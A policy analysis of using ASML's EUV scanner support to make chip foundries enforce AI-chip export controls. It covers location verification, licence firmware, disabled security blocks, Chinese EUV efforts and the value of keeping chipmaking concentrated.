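| Output reports | The foundry, when it finishes wafers | Yes for wafers and dies; finished chips need the packager's count | Missing batches, probably; mislabelled ones, only from other records | Late machines at most |
| Volume caps | The foundry, when it accepts orders | Yes for its own output; not for a customer's orders elsewhere | As for output reports | Late machines; loss of parts only for large, repeated breaches |
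| Customer screening | The foundry, before production | Yes for the direct customer; no for the final user | Often only after someone takes a chip apart | Only if the foundry ignored clear warnings |
| Refusal of unapproved designs | A regulator approves the design; the foundry checks before it makes reticles | Yes, once it has the approvals | Yes, if inspectors can compare files or sample chips | Yes, for deliberate breaches |
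| Unique chip identities | The designer provides the fuses; a tester writes the number | Only if it does the testing | Yes, when someone reads the chip and checks a registry | Late machines, if the foundry did the testing |
| Mandatory security blocks | The designer draws them; the vendor's firmware may control them | It can print them, but not keep them working | A missing block, by examining the chip; a disabled one, by running it | Only if the foundry knowingly printed a design without them |
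| Location verification | The vendor and the chip's owner, after installation | No | Silence would show, but not its cause | No |
| Limits on use after sale | The owner, the cloud company or the vendor's firmware | No | Not to the foundry | No |

A foundry controls its own production, but a volume cap on one designer's chips has to cover every foundry that the designer uses. Only a regulator that received reports from all of them could add up the orders. A designer could get around a cap on the number of chips by ordering fewer, more powerful ones. A cap on total computing performance would prevent this, but the foundry would have to rely on the designer's figures.

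It is hard to decide how much a foundry should have noticed when screening a customer. Sophgo's orders show that a customer can pass a name check and still supply the chips to someone else. Withholding support from a deceived foundry would punish it for the customer's lie, after the dies had already shipped.

Refusing unapproved designs is the duty best suited to a foundry, because the foundry receives each design before production and can turn it down. ASML might also be able to help enforce this duty by technical means. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests locking manufacturing equipment to one approved design, so that an international body would have to authorise any other. The proposal concerns factories that make a small security chip, but a similar lock on an EUV scanner would make it reject reticles that are not on an approved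 list.

Such a lock on an EUV scanner would have two serious weaknesses. The scanner identifies a reticle by its label, so a dishonest foundry could put an approved label on a different pattern. Whoever managed the list could also halt production for any of TSMC's hundreds of customers, and foundries would see that as another remote shut-off.

Location verification needs a chip that is switched on and connected to a network. In a common method, a server in a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

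Maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server, or within about 1,000 if the signal travelled through optical fibre, which slows light by about a third. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

The check still depends on the key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the key. A smuggler could then answer the check from a computer near the server while the chip ran in another country. Tee and Happel propose identifying processors by their physical characteristics instead, and recognised up to 100 per cent of them in small tests. More general checks of a processor's identity do not show where the machine is, as *Unprivileged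 Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out.

Limits on use could include a ban on training large AI models without permission. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed firmware that would stop a chip unless it had a licence from a regulator. Each licence would name one chip and allow a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last about six and a half days at 1.8 billion cycles a second. The chip would record each licence it used, so its owner could not reuse it.

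Petrie estimated that a robust version of the firmware would take about six months to develop and that an update could install it on chips already sold. The vendor would have to write and sign it, and the foundry would have no role. No major vendor appears to have released such firmware since.

### A security block that is present but disabled

Suppose a government requires every AI chip to contain a circuit that stops it from running without a licence. The designer includes the circuit, along with a bypass that lets testers run the chip before it has a licence. After the last test, the testers are supposed to burn a fuse that permanently closes the bypass. The designer's test program skips this step on some chips, so their bypasses stay open.

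The EUV scanner prints the same pattern on these chips as on all the others, so ASML's data would show nothing unusual. An inspector who compared the layout with the approved design would find the licence circuit in the right place. The testing company knows which fuses it burns, but the designer may have given it only a list of positions, without explaining what each fuse does. The packager and the server builder receive a chip that works. The buyer may find out that the chip runs without a licence, but has little reason to complain.

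A regulator could discover the bypass by trying to run finished chips without a licence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests extensive tests on a random sample of perhaps one device in 1,000. If p is the share of devices tested and n is the number that someone has altered, the chance of testing at least one altered device is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

At this sampling rate, the regulator would have about a 10 per cent chance of catching a group of 100 altered chips, a 63 per cent chance with 1,000 and a 99 per cent chance with 5,000. The regulator would need access to finished chips, which a foundry may no longer have.

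The chip could also report its own condition through attestation. It measures its firmware and settings, signs the measurements with its key, and sends them to a computer that compares them with the vendor's reference values. Ansari wrote that this technology did not yet cover groups of Nvidia processors working together. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the newer Blackwell generation does support such groups, which makes attestation more useful for large AI systems.

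Burning fuses in a processor can change its attestation result. Nvidia's *SecureAI Attestation Advisory* describes a repair, made during diagnostics before a customer returns the processor, that burns fuses to permanently switch off a faulty memory channel. Older drivers did not recognise the change, so repaired processors failed attestation. Nvidia said these failures were not a security problem.

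An open bypass could cause a similar failure if the chip's measurements included the bypass's fuse. But the vendor decides what the chip measures and which values count as correct, so a vendor that had deliberately left the bypass open could publish reference values to match. Outside researchers would have trouble checking, because Nvidia publishes few specifications for the system, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) notes.

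Disabling the block through firmware would be easier, because every chip could leave the factory with the block working. Months later, the vendor could release an update that removed the licence check. Petrie's design prevents owners from going back to older firmware, but the chip would accept any newer version signed by the vendor.

Nvidia once removed a restriction of this kind by accident. In 2021 it limited how fast its RTX 3060 graphics card could mine cryptocurrency, then released a test driver that removed the limit in some configurations. Users noticed quickly because many wanted faster mining. Samsung made the card's processor but had no part in the limit or its removal.

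In both versions of the example, the foundry did what the rule required and printed the block. Withholding EUV support from the foundry would punish it for the vendor's decision and would not repair the chips already sold. Much of the existing protection also guards against the chip's owner and assumes that the vendor, which controls the signing key, wants the restriction to work.

### AI chips made without EUV

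A factory without EUV machines can make chips powerful enough to fall under US export controls. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, with a process that used only DUV scanners, and Meta trained its first Llama language models on A100s. The chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance of 4,992, just above the US limit of 4,800.

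A threat to withhold EUV support could still affect chips like the A100 if TSMC made them. TSMC would have to weigh losing its EUV business against the cost of complying with the duty, even if it filled the order without EUV machines. The threat would not affect the Chinese foundry SMIC, which has no EUV scanners.

SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend 950PR, an AI processor, on a 7-nanometre-class process without EUV, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Huawei was aiming to produce about 750,000 of them in 2026. UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese article based on Wall Street Journal reporting, cites unnamed people who estimate Huawei's total AI chip shipments for the year at about 1.5 million, twice as many as in 2025.

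UDN also reports that Nvidia's best AI chips have about four times the computing power of Huawei's best. If all 1.5 million Huawei chips were as powerful as Huawei's best, they would match about 375,000 of Nvidia's best. Many are older and weaker, so the true equivalent is lower. The research firm Bernstein estimated that China had 14 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2025.

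Supply is the main limit on Huawei. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC gets far fewer working dies from each wafer than TSMC does on comparable processes. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next processor, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, while admitting that supply could not keep up.

Chinese chipmakers plan to raise their output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. That target may be unrealistic, but even a fifth of it would more than triple the 2025 figure. A duty enforced only through EUV support would cover none of these chips.

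SMIC depends on ASML for many of its DUV scanners, so a government could in theory attach conditions to support for those machines. But the Chinese government would almost certainly forbid SMIC to accept those conditions.

### Installed chips and resale

An AI chip in a data centre can run for years without any service from the foundry that made it, whereas an EUV scanner wears out parts every few months. Pressure on a foundry can therefore affect only chips it has not yet delivered, and the stock of existing chips is already large.

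Epoch AI could not trace about 4.5 million frontier AI chips to a particular company. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch attributed 1.12 million of these to China, and the other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but they may miss smaller sites, which could still hold thousands of chips.

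*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a census of existing chips, based on makers' records and government registers, and says some owners might send theirs back for new security hardware. It says the census should have good coverage because a few large companies own most of the chips. Governments could still hide some chips by pressing companies to falsify their records.

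The vendor has much more influence over installed chips than the foundry does. Petrie suggests that a vendor could require customers to install new firmware to keep their warranty, or that regulators could require the update before approving a customer's future purchases. The warranty requirement is another form of conditional support, this time from the chip vendor. Either condition would work best on large cloud companies that buy new chips every year, and hardly at all on a smuggler who never intends to contact the vendor.

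Resale causes a similar problem. A foundry may carefully check the company that orders a chip, but its contract does not cover the third or fourth owner. Registries could record each transfer, and Ansari considers them possible in the near term. But they would miss a private sale unless someone later inspected the chip or queried it for its ID.

### Packaging and memory are closer to the finished chip

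Most AI chips look like phone processors until the packager adds their high-bandwidth memory. The packager also knows how many units it has completed and can give each a permanent number.

A regulator could compare the packager's figures with those of the memory makers:

Maximum AI chips = memory stacks delivered ÷ stacks per chip

If memory makers delivered 8 million stacks for a processor that uses eight, the packager could have made at most 1 million complete chips. If it reported 900,000, it would have to account for the other 800,000 stacks as stored, damaged or returned. Counting stacks is a much better check than counting exposure passes, because high-bandwidth memory goes into few other products.

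Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative to TSMC's packaging with comparable scale or yield, and only three companies make the memory in quantity. A government could therefore cover most of the world's finished AI chips by regulating a few sites.

Packaging does not need EUV. The wires between dies are much coarser than the wires inside a die, so packagers print them with older lithography, for which Canon also sells machines. ASML's EUV monopoly therefore gives no direct influence over packagers such as ASE and Amkor. TSMC also packages chips, but it would risk its EUV factories if it refused a duty at its packaging sites.

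Samsung and SK Hynix use EUV to print some layers of the memory dies in their high-bandwidth memory, but Micron makes its HBM4, the generation that entered volume production in 2026, on a process without EUV. Samsung also uses a 4-nanometre EUV process for the logic die at the bottom of each HBM4 stack. Losing ASML's support would therefore hurt Samsung's and SK Hynix's high-bandwidth memory sooner than Micron's.

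Packaging is also a practical place to add security hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. The processor would check what the chip was doing and could enforce rules, including limits on the chip's location. Because the processor is small, it would probably not need EUV, so the foundry that printed the AI die might never handle it.

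These control points also have gaps. Huawei has announced its own high-bandwidth memory for the Ascend 950 series, so it would not have to buy from the three big suppliers. Some AI chips don't use this memory at all. For example, Groq's first processor kept its data on the die, and was made with a 14-nanometre process that did not use EUV either.

### Asking designers for certificates

EUV pressure would be most useful if it made foundries demand certificates from designers. An approved inspector would examine the design, confirm that it contained the required security block, and check how the vendor planned to write identities and sign firmware. The inspector would then sign a certificate containing a hash of the layout, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The foundry would compute the hash itself and refuse the order if it did not match the one in the certificate.

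This replaces several duties that a foundry cannot perform with one that it can. The foundry would only have to check a signature and compare two codes, not understand 80 billion transistors. Inspectors could look for production runs without a certificate, and the foundry would be clearly responsible for any they found. Complying would cost the foundry little, so even a small chance of losing ASML's support might persuade it. The 2025 due diligence rule already makes foundries rely on statements from designers, so they have some of the necessary procedures.

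The designers have few alternatives to TSMC, Samsung and Intel. If all three required certificates, a company such as Nvidia could not get a leading-edge AI chip made without one. If only TSMC required them, its customers could start moving designs to Samsung or Intel, although adapting a complicated chip to another foundry's process usually takes more than a year. Dutch licensing gives the least leverage over Intel, so the requirement would work much better with American support.

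A matching hash would prove only that the foundry had received the approved file. Before making reticles, a foundry alters the shapes to compensate for distortions in printing and adds filler patterns to keep the wafer flat, so the reticles never exactly match the layout. Someone would have to repeat the conversion, or take sample chips apart and examine their layers, to confirm that the foundry had not removed the security block. A foundry would normally have little reason to remove it unless its government or an important customer asked.

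The certificate would be a less reliable guide to how the chip behaves later. A vendor could promise to close every bypass and keep the licence check in its firmware, then break the promise. The regulator could punish the vendor or refuse its next design, but the foundry could not have known this would happen.

An approved block might also be insecure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the record of hardware security features as "mixed at best" and finds that outside experts rarely test the ones in AI chips. Firmware updates can correct some mistakes, but usually not flaws in the hardware. If a regulator found a hardware flaw after certifying a popular design, it might have to replace millions of chips or accept that the block did not work.

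Vendors would resist some of the requirements. Nvidia's *No backdoors no kill switches no spyware* calls built-in kill switches "single points of failure" and objects to wiring them permanently into a chip. Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips without such restrictions, but its technical argument is reasonable. Under Petrie's scheme, anyone who stole the regulator's key could issue licences, and a long outage of the licensing service would stop law-abiding owners' chips. Nvidia accepts optional software that its customers control, so certificates for identities or location software would probably meet less opposition than certificates for an off-switch.

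Governments could also demand the certificates without using ASML. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) suggests that the countries that produce advanced AI chips should agree to require security features in them. Belfield leaves this to the third phase of the plan because the features still need development. Such national laws could cover designers and packagers as well as foundries, and governments could fine whichever company broke the rules.

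Ansari's taxonomy helps show which parts of this scheme are ready, because it rates each mechanism on a scale from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative".

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Restricting chipmaking equipment and monitoring factories | Currently deployable |
| Comprehensive controls on chip production | Near-term |
| Chip registry | Near-term |
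| Location checks in software | Near-term |
| Location checks in tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D |
| On-chip measurement of computing | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement | Requires R&D; speculative politically |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work and are not entirely consistent. Ansari calls existing equipment restrictions deployable in the text but lists upstream controls only as near-term in the summary table. The general order is still convincing, because governments already restrict EUV exports and nobody has built a working AI chip with the proposed off-switches.

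Ansari's high rating for equipment controls covers whether governments can restrict machines and watch factories. It does not cover using ASML's support to change what a foundry does, so it does not show that conditional support would work. The scheme also could not enforce mandatory off-switches until the technology is ready. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years before enough chips have them. Foundries could start asking for certificates sooner, but at first the certificates could cover little more than identities, simple location software and the security features that vendors already sell.

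## How long foundries will have no other supplier

TSMC, Samsung and Intel will probably have to buy their EUV scanners from ASML until at least the late 2030s. Nobody in an allied country is close to selling an alternative, and developing one would take roughly ten to fifteen years. Chinese foundries cannot buy EUV scanners, so they would accept a Chinese machine much worse than ASML's.

### The prototype in Shenzhen

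China has a machine that produces EUV light, but as far as anyone outside the project knows, it has not made a working chip. According to Potkin, in *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*, a Reuters investigation of December 2025, a team in Shenzhen finished the prototype in early 2025. The team had failed to match the size of ASML's scanners, so it made the prototype many times larger to get more power, and the machine fills nearly a whole factory floor.

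Former ASML engineers built China's prototype EUV machine by reverse-engineering ASML's machines, and Reuters' sources said that building it without them would have been nearly impossible. Some recruits worked under false names. China began an aggressive campaign in 2019 to hire chip experts working abroad, offering signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines while a camera at each desk films them.

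The prototype's main weakness is its optics. An institute in Changchun got EUV light into the optical system, but the team has struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to those Zeiss makes for ASML. The team also used parts from older ASML machines, some of them bought second-hand through intermediaries, and restricted components from Nikon and Canon. The prototype shows that the engineers understand how an EUV scanner works, but salvaged parts will not be enough to build scanners in quantity.

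Reuters relied on anonymous sources but also reviewed patent filings, recruitment policies and auction listings. Later reports give much the same account. In July 2026 Potkin still described the machine as years from production, and in August *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) called it a prototype "with no chips".

Forecasts of when China will catch up differ by more than a decade. The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* quotes Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, who thinks a single demonstration is possible but a high-volume machine is unlikely within ten years. In the news report *China lags ASML by 15 years in key chipmaking technology*, Frank Rohmund, head of Zeiss's semiconductor division, calls 15 years a "reasonable assumption".

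| Who made the forecast | What it covers | Date it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, per Reuters' sources | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Ahn | A machine for high-volume manufacturing | After 2036 |
| Rohmund | Independently built EUV equipment | About 2041 |

The forecasts differ mostly because they predict different events, a first chip and volume production. China could make its first chip in 2030 and not reach volume production until ten years later, since ASML took 18 years to get from its first working prototype to commercial chips. Rohmund knows better than almost anyone how hard the mirrors are to make, but he cannot see inside the Chinese laboratories, and Zeiss benefits if its customers and investors believe that China is far behind.

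### From a light source to a production machine

In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex exhibited a prototype EUV light source at a trade fair but did not switch it on. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the company claims more than 15 watts of output, over 100 hours of continuous operation and 90 per cent domestic components. No outsider has verified these figures. Langdao expects to take another three to five years to commercialise the source.

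ASML measures the power of its sources at the point where the light enters the rest of the scanner. Langdao apparently measured it at the plasma, before a mirror had collected any of the light. The two figures are related as follows:

Power entering the scanner = laser power × conversion efficiency × share of light delivered by the collector

Langdao reports a 1,000-watt laser and a conversion efficiency of just over 2 per cent. Together these give about 20 watts at the plasma, which is consistent with its claim. Assuming a collector delivered 30 per cent of that light, about 6 watts would enter a scanner. ASML's sources delivered about 250 watts when volume production started in 2018 and 2019. Matching that at Langdao's efficiency, with the same assumed collector, would take a laser of about 42,000 watts, and the collector would have to survive far more heat and tin debris.

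A strong result in a short test also doesn't mean that a product is close. The Japanese laser maker Gigaphoton ran an EUV light source at 118 watts for ten minutes in 2014, but ASML's production scanners use ASML's own source. The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* says commercial EUV machines now produce more than 600 watts. It also says Zeiss's mirrors have up to 100 very thin layers of silicon and molybdenum, and quotes Ahn as saying that even ASML could not build an EUV scanner without Zeiss.

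Ahn suspects that China publicises its prototypes partly to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University gives another reason in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), saying that state-funded projects are under pressure to show results and attract more money.

A scanner can matter to a government even if it is not commercially viable. Suppose a Chinese scanner received 25 watts of light and ran for 30 per cent of the year. If an ASML scanner with 600 watts spends 8.2 seconds exposing a wafer and 8.2 seconds handling it, the Chinese one would need about 205 seconds for each pass. At 20 passes per wafer, it would finish about 2,300 wafers a year, enough for 148,000 large AI dies. If 15 per cent of them worked, about 22,000 would be usable. That would be too few for Huawei to build a business on, but might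 be enough to equip a military data centre.

Chinese foundries could stop depending on ASML sooner for immersion DUV scanners, which they already use to make AI chips. In summer 2026, after reports that China had developed its own immersion scanner, South Korea's industry minister called the progress "shocking and faster than expected", according to The Korea Herald's *China’s homegrown DUV jolts chip industry, but yield test looms*. Shim Dae-yong, a former SK Hynix vice-president, told the newspaper that it would take at least two to three years to prove the machine in mass production. He thought that only 10 to 20 per cent of the chips might work at first, whereas mass production generally requires 70 per cent.

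James puts planned Chinese output at five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. SMIC therefore could not replace its ASML scanners for some years, but any leverage over it through DUV support is already shrinking.

### X-rays, accelerators and stamps

Three other technologies often come up as challengers to ASML, and none of them is likely to free an allied foundry within this decade.

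In October 2025, the American start-up Substrate announced a lithography machine that uses a particle accelerator to make X-rays, which have a shorter wavelength than EUV light. It published images of features about 12 nanometres wide and said it hoped to produce chips in 2028. Dylan Patel's firm SemiAnalysis took the images seriously but stressed how much Substrate still had to prove. Good images of a few patterns show little about how many wafers the machine can print in an hour or how well it aligns one layer with the next.

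Earlier attempts at X-ray lithography failed. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"*, which responded to claims about a Chinese accelerator, says the technique "died" and that synchrotrons (ring-shaped accelerators) are useful for research but impractical for manufacturing. Substrate's design may avoid the old problems, but the company plans to run its own factories, so its success would give TSMC a competitor rather than a new supplier. Chip designers would gain a foundry unaffected by a threat to withhold ASML's EUV support.

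xLight, another American start-up, wants to replace only the light source. It is developing a free-electron laser, which makes EUV light by sending fast electrons through a row of magnets, and says one laser could supply up to 20 ASML scanners. In December 2025 the US Commerce Department agreed to invest up to $150 million in the company, which was aiming for its first wafers by 2028. ASML had looked at free-electron lasers about ten years earlier and stayed with tin droplets.

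A foundry that used xLight's light source would still need ASML for the scanner but no longer need droplet generators and collectors, the parts that wear out fastest, so its scanners would deteriorate much more slowly if ASML stopped supporting them. The Dutch government would lose leverage, but the United States would keep most of its own because an American company would still make the light source.

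Canon's nanoimprint lithography machine presses a stamp into the resist and needs no EUV light. Canon put it on sale in October 2023, claiming it could print lines 14 nanometres wide. The company delivered a machine to a research institute in Texas the following year and hoped to sell 10 to 20 a year within three to five years. Because the stamp touches the wafer, a particle can damage the stamp, which then repeats the defect on every chip it prints. Memory makers can tolerate some defects because their chips contain spare cells. Nanoimprint could therefore replace some EUV passes at SK Hynix or Micron well before TSMC could rely on it for a large AI processor.

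### How long a replacement would take

EUV's history is the best guide to how long an allied foundry would have to wait for another supplier. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* says the technology took more than 20 years to develop from a concept.

| Step | What happened before | Estimate for a well-funded successor |
|---|---|---|
| Making the light source powerful enough | About 10 watts in 2007 to 250 watts in 2018–19 | 5 to 8 years |
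| Getting from a working prototype to commercial chips | 2001 to 2019 at ASML, partly at the same time | 8 to 12 years in all, including the source |
| Tuning a factory's process | 2 to 3 years at SK Hynix after it adopted immersion scanners | 2 to 3 years |
| Expanding the production of optics | 4 years from groundbreaking to the first new building at Zeiss | 4 years, alongside the other steps |

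The right-hand column is a judgement. A successor would develop EUV faster than ASML did because it would know that the technology works and could use existing reticles, resists and pellicles. Development and factory tuning together would take ten to fifteen years, so a decision in 2027 would lead to volume production between 2037 and 2042.

It could take longer if Zeiss refused to help, which is likely, because ASML owns almost a quarter of Zeiss's semiconductor business. Zeiss also has little spare capacity, since its output already limits how many lithography machines ASML can build, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*. A new supplier without Zeiss would face the same optics problem as the team in Shenzhen, though with better access to Western and Japanese engineers.

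A foundry would still depend on ASML's support after the monopoly on new machines ended, because replacing its fleet would take years. If the new company immediately built 48 scanners a year, as many as ASML sold in 2025, and sold them all to TSMC, it would take just over four years to deliver 200. Until then, TSMC would need ASML's parts for the machines it had not yet replaced, unless it had learned to maintain them itself.

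Buying Chinese scanners would not help TSMC, Samsung or Intel much even if the Shenzhen project succeeded. The US government would almost certainly object, and the foundries would then depend on China instead of the Netherlands.

### Whether pressure speeds up the search

Using ASML to put pressure on a foundry makes an alternative supplier more valuable to that foundry. ASML's finance chief made this argument about China in October 2026, warning that the MATCH Act would push the country to build its own tools, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. ASML has a commercial interest in this view because it wants to keep selling older machines to China. Shilov's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind* reports that the chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, believes the EUV ban has left China 10 to 15 years behind, but notes that Chinese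 toolmakers could one day compete with ASML outside China.

Supporters of tighter controls reply that China would have built its own machines anyway. The Chinese government set targets for domestic chipmaking in 2015, three years before the United States began pressing the Dutch to block EUV sales. Continued sales and servicing also give Chinese engineers parts to copy and machines to learn from. Reuters' reporting supports some of this. Its sources said that export restrictions had slowed China for years and that the prototype depended on parts from older ASML machines.

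Both arguments are probably partly right. Controls made China want its own scanners more and made them harder to build. Huawei is the clearest example of a customer that reacted, as it helped organise China's lithography effort after losing TSMC as a supplier. *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (Li, 2026) describes how the company backs lithography suppliers and connects them with chipmakers such as SMIC. It is impossible to know whether China is now closer to an EUV scanner than it would have been without controls.

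TSMC, Samsung and Intel have less reason than SMIC to accept a worse scanner because they can still buy the best machines. If one of them switched, it would lose customers to the others, whereas SMIC has no EUV scanners to give up. For now, chipmakers are becoming more dependent on ASML. The Korea Herald reported in April 2026 that Samsung had ordered about 20 EUV scanners for a new factory and that SK Hynix had committed 11.9 trillion won to EUV machines.

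They do have the money to fund an alternative, and they have paid for lithography research before. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung together promised ASML €1.38 billion for research and bought 23 per cent of its shares, partly to speed up EUV. A foundry can treat a second supplier as insurance:

Value of the alternative = yearly chance of a cut-off × loss from a cut-off × years of protection

If a cut-off would cost TSMC one quarter of its EUV sales, about $32 billion, and had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, an alternative to ASML would be worth $320 million a year to TSMC, or $3.2 billion over ten years. At a 5 per cent yearly chance, it would be worth $16 billion over ten years. If the alternative cost an assumed $10 billion to develop, TSMC would break even over ten years at a yearly chance of about 3 per cent. This calculation overstates the investment's value because TSMC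 would spend the money more than ten years before the protection began.

TSMC would not develop a new scanner to avoid a quarterly report that costs $5 million. But if the government enforced the report by threatening to stop TSMC's machines, TSMC would have to protect itself against that threat and against whatever the next government might demand. It would start with cheaper measures, such as storing parts, lobbying in Washington and perhaps investing in xLight. Late deliveries would give TSMC much less reason to look for another supplier than a public threat to cut off parts would.

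### Preserving the concentration

Another argument for caution is that governments may later need a narrow supply chain for a more important purpose, stopping the development of very dangerous AI systems. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the concentration of chipmaking a "governance asset". Barnett argues that governments should actively preserve it so that they keep the ability to stop such development, even if they see no need to use that ability today.

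Barnett's plan builds on the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Governments would prohibit training runs above a certain amount of computing and track every new AI chip. Tracking is feasible while a few factories make nearly all of the chips. If many more countries could make them, inspectors might miss some, and the spread of production would be difficult to reverse. Barnett thinks keeping production concentrated is much easier than finding chips already sold, and recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment, or at a minimum letting it spread only to places likely to accept inspections later.

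Barnett also argues that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so governments should act early. Acting now would be a fairly small burden, because few countries have advanced chip factories and most of those that do are American allies.

The main objection is that restrictions can cause the spread they are meant to prevent. Akimitsu describes the concentration in AI's supply chain as "built rather than geological", so industrial policy can change it. The evidence for this comes from minerals, whose reserves are less concentrated than the refineries that process them. The point applies at least as well to ASML, whose monopoly rests on decades of engineering. But another country would need much longer to copy an EUV scanner than to build a refinery. Barnett warns that countries expecting a ban on advanced AI might stockpile chips first. By the same logic, a country that expected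 to lose access to scanners would try to build its own.

This objection is stronger against threats to allied foundries than against Barnett's proposal. China is already trying to replace ASML, so refusing to sell it EUV scanners adds little to its motivation and limits the number of advanced factories. TSMC and Samsung are not trying to replace ASML, but a threat could lead them to start.

But a second supplier in an allied country would do much less damage to Barnett's plan than to conditional support, which depends on ASML being the only supplier. If an American company started selling EUV scanners to TSMC, the Dutch government could no longer threaten TSMC by withholding new machines. Barnett's plan requires that there be few factories, in countries that cooperate, and inspectors would still have the same few to watch as long as both suppliers refused to sell elsewhere.

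How much the erosion matters depends on when governments expect to need the leverage. A government that thought it might have to restrain AI development by 2030 could use ASML heavily now and lose little, because no allied foundry could replace ASML's scanners in time. A government that wanted to keep that option until 2045 would do better to save this leverage for a serious breach and enforce routine duties through its own laws.
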